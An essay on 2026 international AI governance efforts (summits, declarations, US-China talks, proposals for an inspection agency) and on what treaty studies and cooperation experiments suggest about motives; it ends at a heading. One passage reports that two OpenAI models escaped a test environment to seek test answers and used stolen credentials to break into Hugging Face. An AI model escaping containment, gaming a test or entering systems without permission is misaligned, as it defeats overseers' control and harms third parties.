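Governments have the public authority that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees lack, and in 2026 they issued a series of statements on AI. Almost none of them require companies to change how they build or release models. The statements are still useful evidence about motives, because leaders gave reasons for backing them and their governments sometimes acted contrary to those reasons.

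### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Quartz reported that the summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release, and plans for an expert panel like the UN's panel on climate change. The vetting depended on the companies' cooperation.

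The Council of Europe, which had earlier produced the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Members must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty exempts national security and lets each member choose how to deal with private companies, which build the leading models. China did not take part in the negotiations.

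In February 2025 a summit in Paris ended with a statement that urged countries to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States refused to sign. A year later it signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, along with China and 84 other countries. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate, and that critics found it too generic to protect the public.

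### Eight initiatives

Governments launched or enlarged eight initiatives between June and November 2026.

| Initiative | Who backs it | What they agreed to | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (enlarged 25–26 June) | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding cooperation on supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | China |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel (6–7 July) | All 193 UN members | To talk, and to receive scientific reports | Nobody, though the United States took part only at working level |
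| World AI Cooperation Organization (16 July) | China and 28 other countries | To found an intergovernmental body in Shanghai | Most UN members, including the United States |
| G20 Carolina Principles (2 September) | All G20 members | Non-binding: use existing rules first and regulate only the gaps | Countries outside the G20 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September) | 32 countries and the European Commission by 20 November | Non-binding: seek mandatory testing and explore an international institution | At first, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India |
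| Paris declaration (9 November) | Six governments and ten companies at first, 18 leaders by 23 November | A common way to test models, and publication of results | The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signers |
| Bridgetown Call to Action (23 November) | A summit that the UN and Barbados hosted | Non-binding: invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity | Nobody negotiated a text for governments to sign |
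| Manchester Compact (proposed 30 November) | Britain | Nothing yet | Every other country, until talks begin |

The Shanghai organisation has the strongest legal basis of the eight because it is based on a formal agreement between states. But the aims listed in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) are broad, such as keeping AI's development "beneficial, safe and equitable", and none of them limits what a member's companies may build.

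### Supply chains and lighter rules

Commercial gain is easiest to see in Pax Silica, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as an American initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined at its second summit in June. The State Department then offered money for a system to speed members' shipments through ports and customs, starting with a trial in Panama. Joining therefore brings countries a benefit that outsiders may not get, as it did under the ozone treaty's trade rules. In exchange, members promise to keep goods flowing, which is easier than promising to hold back. Fear of rivals also matters, because China processes most of the world's rare earths.

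The G20's principles also came from a wish for growth. Ministers from the world's largest economies adopted them after a two-day, US-hosted meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovation as a driver of growth" had brought the members together. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), governments should apply their existing rules for each sector and write new ones only where those fall short. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) adds that governments should avoid creating new regulators for AI.

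This approach suits an AI system that reads X-rays, because a health regulator already understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because no existing regulator is responsible for a model that can find flaws in banking software, suggest experiments to a virologist and help design its own successor. The principles allow new rules for "novel considerations", so a government that takes these dangers seriously could act without breaking its commitments.

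The American delegation had wanted this kind of text. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia attended, which is unusual at a meeting of ministers. That week, the head of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for financial crises, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to the financial system.

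### What poorer countries want

The UN held six months of consultations before its dialogue in Geneva and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means help with the computers, skills and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments may still take the dangers seriously. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Almost no other government has a frontier developer to restrain. Governments without one can be left without the technology, or be harmed when a system built abroad fails or attacks them, and capacity helps with both. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as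 risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes a UN envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, on how uneven that capacity is: rich countries have 500 teams that respond to cyber incidents, and low-income countries have six.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). China has courted these countries. Its foreign ministry presented the World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to what poorer countries wanted and a way to share the gains from AI. The ministry may be sincere, but the organization also wins China allies, and a country that builds its services on Chinese models is likely to keep buying Chinese chips and software.

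The Bridgetown summit discussed the same demands alongside safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI, and that Guterres wanted countries to develop a common risk-management framework within a year. He hoped it would include shared testing methods and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill had said in advance that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", so even if governments meet the deadline, each will decide for itself what to do with it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep pressing governments after that.

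Trading access to AI for safety resembles the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most countries asking for help with AI have nothing dangerous to give up. The United States and China would have to hold back, and would probably have to pay as well. Shared processors in the Caribbean would be useful, but would not make either power less tempted to race the other.

Small countries have some influence as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that a buyer should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, went further in a message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration before they can sell in a market. This would work like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty if enough large markets took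 part, but Barbados could not insist on such a condition alone.

### Fear of accidents

The main reason the Finnish and Norwegian leaders give for their call is fear of harm. They wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in testing, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real computer systems without permission. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment to look for the answers to the test they were taking, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

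The leaders asked for three things. Companies should adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release and give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and call countries together when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold. Of the 2026 texts with such wide support, this one comes closest to proposing an inspectorate.

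Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the European Commission signed this call at its launch. All of them belong to the G20, which had adopted the American principles nineteen days earlier. The two positions are compatible because the principles mainly concern domestic rules, while the call concerns an international institution. But governments that endorse both have not yet had to choose between them, and neither requires them to give anything up.

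*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the most important absentees on 22 September: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Within ten weeks, France had organised its own declaration and Britain had proposed another. In all three European initiatives, governments ask for testing, openness about incidents and independent checks. Leaders evidently like to host agreements as well as join them. Their wish for prestige can start talks, but here it has also left companies with several overlapping sets of promises.

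The French text is the most detailed, and companies signed it alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Hugging Face also signed, four months after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. Google DeepMind and Meta were not among the first signatories. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish findings that are not sensitive, and to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The last promise is only as strict as those national standards, so it adds little in the United States, which has no licensing system for frontier models.

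Britain's proposal followed an attack at home. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute had warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

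- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help with testing, which they could use even if the compact fails. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing an AI law of its own. Other governments may wonder why they should accept limits that Britain hasn't yet written for itself. The greater difficulty, identified in Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), is that the plan needs the United States and China. Both are in the G20, which makes it a better place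 to try than Paris was, but both have just endorsed principles there that discourage new regulation.

### The United States and China

When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Such talks had begun in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place. The only firm result from that period came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

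*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, gives the fullest account of the American reasoning. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the United States and China would set up a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He was thinking of criminals and terrorists who might use AI against the financial system. He also said the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance.

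A shared fear of terrorists is a promising starting point because the two governments can want the same thing without trusting each other's intentions. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and once a model is public, nobody can keep it from criminals. At the G20 meeting in September, Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, described openness as part of AI's nature and a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). To do what Bessent wanted, China might have to give up a policy that attracts users around the world.

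Bessent's confidence in the American lead also recalls the Baruch Plan. Like Soviet leaders in 1946, Chinese leaders have reason to suspect rules that the United States proposes while it is ahead. But the lead may be small. Fudan University cites Stanford University figures that put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. A small lead can make both sides more anxious, since either might expect to be ahead next year.

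In the chip trade, the desire for profit conflicts with the fear of rivals. Around the time of the visit, the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000. American firms wanted the income. The US government required a share of the revenue and routed the chips through the United States for testing. By 25 May Nvidia had delivered none. Chinese officials worried about tampering and about relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off, and China's own manufacturers already supplied 41 per cent of its market for AI chips. Each government was willing to give up some money to avoid depending on the other. If they won't trust each other over a sale that benefits both, they will find it even harder to agree to hold back on AI.

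The United States is stricter on AI at home than in its diplomacy. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licences. Yet Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that over the next two months officials used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The administration had urged the G20 to avoid new regulators, but it was in effect acting as one itself, with few published rules. This suggests that it objects less to controlling AI than to sharing that control with other countries.

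### Developers who ask for help slowing down

The letter that Nolan describes, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They worried mainly that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control.

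The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that many of those he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later. The signatories describe an assurance game in which no company expects to slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals, so they want a neutral party that can check that everybody has slowed.

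Outsiders have some reason for doubt. A pause that binds everyone would keep today's leaders ahead, and a company gives up nothing by writing a letter to the government. In May, Anthropic had published a report urging tighter controls to stop Chinese laboratories from catching up. Amodei's two views may be consistent, since a company that fears careless rivals will want them slowed too. But a Chinese official who read the report and then the letter could easily conclude that the purpose of pacing the frontier is to keep China behind.

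Four months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on more capable AI.

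The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay may still have value as a precedent, and the extra weeks of security work could prevent a theft or an accident. It is also the clearest case so far of a leading AI company accepting a disadvantage that no law required. But if one of the most willing companies can postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, voluntary restraint by single companies will not determine how fast AI advances.

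### Proposals for an international agency

Three existing organisations have served as models for a global AI agency. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI systems. Under their proposal, any project above a certain level of ability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, undergo audits and meet safety standards. Guterres supported the idea the same year. The idea appeals because inspectors could give rivals the assurance sought in the staff letter. But the IAEA relies on the Security Council to act against countries that break the rules, and the two countries with the most AI to inspect can both veto such action.

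Aviation is a gentler model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards and audits national aviation authorities instead of individual airlines. Other countries do most of the enforcing. American regulators, for example, stop a country's airlines from adding routes to the United States if that country's safety authority falls below the standard. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI, in which an international body would certify each country's regulation. Members would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries the chips they need.

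The aviation model relies on profit to make companies comply, and it would fit Macron's idea of a condition for entering a market. But an airline has to land in the countries it serves, while an AI company can use a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory. Importing countries may also have less leverage over AI developers than over car makers, because a country without its own frontier developer might lose more from boycotting American models than the developers would.

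The physics laboratory CERN is the model for joint research. Some proposals would have governments pool money and computers for safety research only. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues warned that such a project would need access to companies' best models, which the companies might refuse, and could draw safety researchers away from where they are most needed. A bolder plan by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would allow only one international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race to build it if everyone obeyed, but it would also make the laboratory a major target for spies, and its members would have to agree on who may use what it builds. CERN's founders avoided that dispute because its discoveries had no obvious military or commercial use and its scientists published them.

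### Inspecting software

The standard objection to an IAEA for AI is that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work, partly because nuclear inspectors can measure physical materials. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce and leaves traces that a swab can pick up. An AI model is a file, so anyone who steals or downloads it can copy it in hours without leaving such traces.

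Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors can count chips instead of files. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies can make the best ones, and the buildings that house them draw a great deal of power. A rough calculation shows the scale. Take a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which an American order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report to the government. An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need:

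10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, these would use around 40 megawatts, as much as a sizeable town. Satellites and electricity records could help inspectors find such a site. Each of the Chinese companies that the US government approved in May could have bought enough H200s for two runs of this size at once.

A threshold based on computing is hard to maintain because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Inspectors have long treated 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. If the computing requirement fell sixfold each year, an equally capable model would need about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. Eight hundred chips use roughly one megawatt and would fit in a small data centre that looks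 like any other. The threshold would have to fall just as fast, until it covered many ordinary businesses.

Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing, but companies and armies will not want them to look. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check without showing inspectors the model. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the owner would keep a record of the training. A computer that both sides trust could later repeat a short part of the training and check that it produced the same fingerprint. Countries would also have to track where chips go, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

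This answers part of Soviet leaders' objection to the Baruch Plan, because inspectors would learn less about everything else. But the method needs chips with trustworthy features built in, and China is making more of its own chips. The July staff letter said the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development, so its signatories did not think methods like this were ready.

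Most of the 2026 texts chose a simpler aim, testing finished models. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models as the first item of a UN road map. Tests can reveal what a model can do even if little computing went into it. But they work only on models that a developer hands over, and the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Inspection therefore looks feasible for large, declared training projects, much as it is for declared nuclear material. Hidden projects are harder to inspect, as in Iraq, and with AI the difficulty grows every year.

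### The case against global rules

Opponents of global rules point out that if AI can speed up the search for drugs or improve hurricane warnings, holding it back for a year means people die who would have lived, though nobody can identify them. In Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that it needed to spread faster in poorer countries. These aims can coexist because the strictest proposals concern only the few most capable models, and a clinic could go on using last year's. A longer pause would do more harm, because the older models that clinics use were once among the most capable.

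A second worry is that rules could concentrate power. Safety audits cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one, so strict rules may protect the firms that helped to write them. A world authority that could stop AI projects would itself be powerful, and authoritarian governments would have votes in it. Supporters of rules also worry about concentrated power. Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from governments to a few companies and individuals. Rules that apply only above a high threshold can spare small firms, and a body that sets standards and reports incidents would hold much less power than a single world laboratory. But no design removes the trade-off that an agency with more power to stop dangerous projects could also do more harm if that power were misused.

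Weak enforcement is the objection with the most historical support. A rule that careful countries keep and reckless ones break can leave the world worse off than no rule, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme showed. Such a rule might also persuade the public that the problem is under control. The objection is strong against a halt in training that nobody can verify, because each country would lose by being the only one to comply. Shared tests and incident reports are much less vulnerable to it, because a government that learns how another country's AI system escaped its controls can protect its own systems, even if some countries report nothing.

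## What treaty studies and laboratory games show about motives

The objection that weakly enforced rules fail applies beyond AI. A writer can make global rules look strong by citing the ozone layer, or weak by citing Soviet germ weapons. Statistical comparisons of many treaties and experiments are harder to skew by choosing cases. In experiments, researchers can also change one motive at a time and see whether people behave differently.

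### Which treaties achieve their aims

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first systematic review of treaties' effects. They gathered 224 studies that measured those effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had, on average, no measurable effect. The team had announced its main comparisons in advance, in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

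In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that, for treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement such as financial penalties or expulsion was the only feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

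These results are discouraging for anyone who wants rules without profit. A trade treaty gives each member access to markets it would lose by cheating, while a human rights treaty mostly benefits a government's own citizens, so other governments have little reason to retaliate when it breaks the treaty. The gains themselves may matter more than formal punishment, since members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty from 1948 to 1994, authorised sanctions only once.

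But a treaty with no measurable effect may still have had some effect. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, Hoffman's team divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to get a Z-statistic. If a treaty cuts pollution by an estimated 4 per cent with a standard error of 2 points, its Z-statistic is 2. If another cuts pollution by an estimated 20 per cent with a standard error of 20 points, its Z-statistic is only 1, although its estimated effect is five times as large. The method therefore favours subjects with plentiful, precise data, such as trade, where customs officers have counted imports for centuries. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied some treaties too little to detect a benefit.

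The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments do not add penalties to treaties at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Some trade agreements contain enforceable clauses on labour, civil rights or the environment, which ought to combine the advantages of profit and penalties. But World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports few significant effects from these clauses.

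Studies in the review found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which is more encouraging for norms. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change what governments think is expected of them. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already decided to change.

### Later evidence on environmental treaties

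Newer studies of single treaties are often more favourable. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) estimated that countries emitted about 9 per cent less carbon dioxide after ratifying the Kyoto Protocol than they otherwise would have. It found no clear effect from the protocol's extension, which Japan, Russia and the United States did not join. The 9 per cent figure is hard to interpret because most of the countries that ratified, including China, had no target to meet. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr had earlier found a 7 per cent cut among countries that did have targets, but those countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so their total carbon footprint did not fall.

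A group of treaties on cross-border air pollution did better. Ten years after countries ratified three protocols agreed between 1985 and 1991, their emissions of the pollutants concerned were 18 to 22 per cent lower than in a comparison group. Researchers built that group by combining data from countries that had not ratified, so that its earlier emissions matched those of the countries that had. The protocols had no serious penalties, but sulphur and smog also harm the country that emits them, so governments were partly protecting their own people.

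*Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt) covers six international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018. Countries had slightly less fine-particle pollution when the organisations working with them performed better. Pollution was about 26.3 at the worst level of performance and 25.5 at the best, on a scale that ran from 3.5 to 83.1. Organisations with more money and more independence from governments had better results. This matters for any future AI agency because governments tend to give new agencies little of either.

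### Whether keeping a promise means much

Governments appear to keep most of their treaty promises, which seems to contradict Hoffman's discouraging average. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former US Air Force official, explained this record by arguing that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Governments negotiate terms they can accept, and their officials then follow the rules by habit because reconsidering every promise would take too much time. Breaches usually result from unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time it takes to change an economy. Advice, aid and openness remedy these problems better than punishment does.

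Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a good compliance record may only mean that treaties require little. They compared treaties to school orchestras, which make few mistakes if they choose easy music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides had planned.

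Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries cutting tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Deeper cuts benefit both countries, but the gain from cheating rises faster. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The history of trade rules fits this pattern. When governments replaced GATT with the World Trade Organization, they agreed to deeper cuts and made punishment much more automatic.

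The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s is their best example of deliberate cheating. It set real limits on warships, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about a fifth heavier than they had announced. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of skill can explain the extra weight.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that compliance does not guarantee success, citing whaling countries that obeyed their quotas while whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. They also argued that a loose agreement can lead to a stricter one, and the ozone treaty supports this. Downs and colleagues classed it as shallow because most of the early cuts came before ratification, but its members went on to end CFC production.

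The argument about depth is more worrying for dangerous technologies, because even perfect compliance with a shallow agreement, such as the vehicle rules, would be little evidence of whether governments would keep a promise to slow down AI. Aid and clearer wording can help a government that wants to comply, but they would not have changed the minds of the officials who ran Biopreparat.

### Fear of a danger with known odds

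Experiments can test fear more directly. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate fund. If a group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had not paid in. If it raised less, they lost those savings with a probability they knew from the start. A group could reach the target if every member paid €2 each round.

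| Chance of losing savings if the group failed | Average left per person if nobody paid | Left per person if everyone paid €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, failing was the sensible choice, because a group that paid nothing kept more on average. At 90 per cent, each player could expect to be five times better off if everybody paid a fair share, yet half the groups still failed. Many narrowly missed the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* treats as the worst possible outcome. Those players had given away much of their money and then usually lost the rest. They feared the loss, but each also hoped someone else would make up the difference.

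Inequality adds a dispute about who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of the game in which players started with between €20 and €60. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than the richer ones.

Fear also motivates people less when the benefit is far in the future. In a related game, players cooperated less when they had to wait several weeks for their reward, and even less when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. This is a problem for rules on heritable editing, because its worst effects might not appear for decades.

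### Fear of a danger at an unknown point

The players in Milinski's game knew that €120 would make them safe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg removed that certainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip a student paid into the group's pool earned each member 5 cents. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every member lost €15.

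Most groups reached the target of 150 chips. Groups still cooperated well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. But when the target would be a random number between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain.

The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to the person who pays it. Suppose the target is known to be 150 and the other members' payments leave the pool one chip short. Whoever pays the last chip saves €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". Now suppose the target could be anything from 100 to 200 and the pool already holds more than 100 chips. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the person paying, and the pool returns another 5 cents. The game is again a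 prisoner's dilemma, because a €1 chip is worth only 20 cents to the person who pays it but €2 to the ten members together.

A slightly uncertain target does less damage. If the possible targets cover a range of *W* chips, an extra €1 chip pays for itself only when:

15 ÷ *W* + 0.05 > 1, or *W* < about 16

In later experiments, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested different ranges on either side of such a dividing line. Groups behaved much as the theory predicted, cooperating when the uncertainty was small and failing when it was large. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce the uncertainty about the real climate to nearly zero.

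Because nobody can name a danger threshold for AI, warnings about it resemble the version of the game in which groups failed. Better science might help, but only if it greatly narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Agreeing on a limit, such as an amount of computing power, would give everyone a clear target, but it would not recreate the version in which groups succeeded, because slightly exceeding the limit might do no harm and a country would still be tempted to try.

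Even when the threshold was uncertain, people contributed more than when there was no threshold and damage rose with each missing chip. But they promised less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had promised. Groups coped better when some members signalled early that they would contribute their share.

### People who cooperate if others do

Many people cooperate in experiments even when neither profit nor fear gives them a reason to. In a typical public-goods game, four people each receive 20 tokens. Each token a player keeps earns that player 1 point. Each token put into a joint project earns all four players 0.4 points each, or 1.6 in total. A selfish player keeps everything, because a contributed token returns only 0.4 points to the person who gives it, but all four would be better off if everyone contributed.

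Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Just under a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. This helps explain why contributions usually start fairly high and then fall round by round. Conditional cooperators see free riders in their group and give less, which leads other conditional cooperators to do the same.

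The norm of doing one's part if others do theirs is evidently common, but telling someone who follows it that everybody is racing may be enough to make that person race too.

Talking helps even when nobody can enforce a promise, which is surprising if people care only about their own payoffs. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups playing a game like Milinski's did better when they could share their feelings and expectations, even when members came from different cultures. Messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they kept cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind. The experiment suggests that negotiators gain more by organising willing countries than by trying to persuade unwilling ones, but only where the willing can succeed without the rest. A pause in AI development could not succeed if either the United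 States or China stayed out.

### What Elinor Ostrom found

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who had more at stake than students do. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described farmers, fishers and herders who had shared resources for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let residents send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and the villagers enforced it themselves.

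In arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, and users helped write the rules. They watched one another or employed monitors who answered to them. Penalties were small for a first offence and grew with repeated offences, and users had a cheap way to settle disputes. Ostrom and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner also tested some of these features in the laboratory. Groups did best when they could talk and choose their own penalties. Penalties without discussion worked much less well, because players spent so much on punishing each other.

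Chayes and Chayes cited Ostrom's work as evidence that norms can operate without a ruler, but they noted that it concerned fairly small communities in contained circumstances. Countries resemble those communities in that there are fewer than 200 of them, they cannot move away, and they will be dealing with one another for a long time. The biologists who kept the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1974 resembled them even more closely.

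Ostrom's villagers relied on penalties as well as goodwill, though. A herder who broke the rule risked losing income and standing among neighbours. Their example shows that people can make and enforce rules without a central authority, but not that rules work without enforcement. Breaches are also easier to detect in a village, where people can count a neighbour's cows from the path, than in a foreign laboratory, where a government cannot count the experiments.

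### When a fine becomes a price

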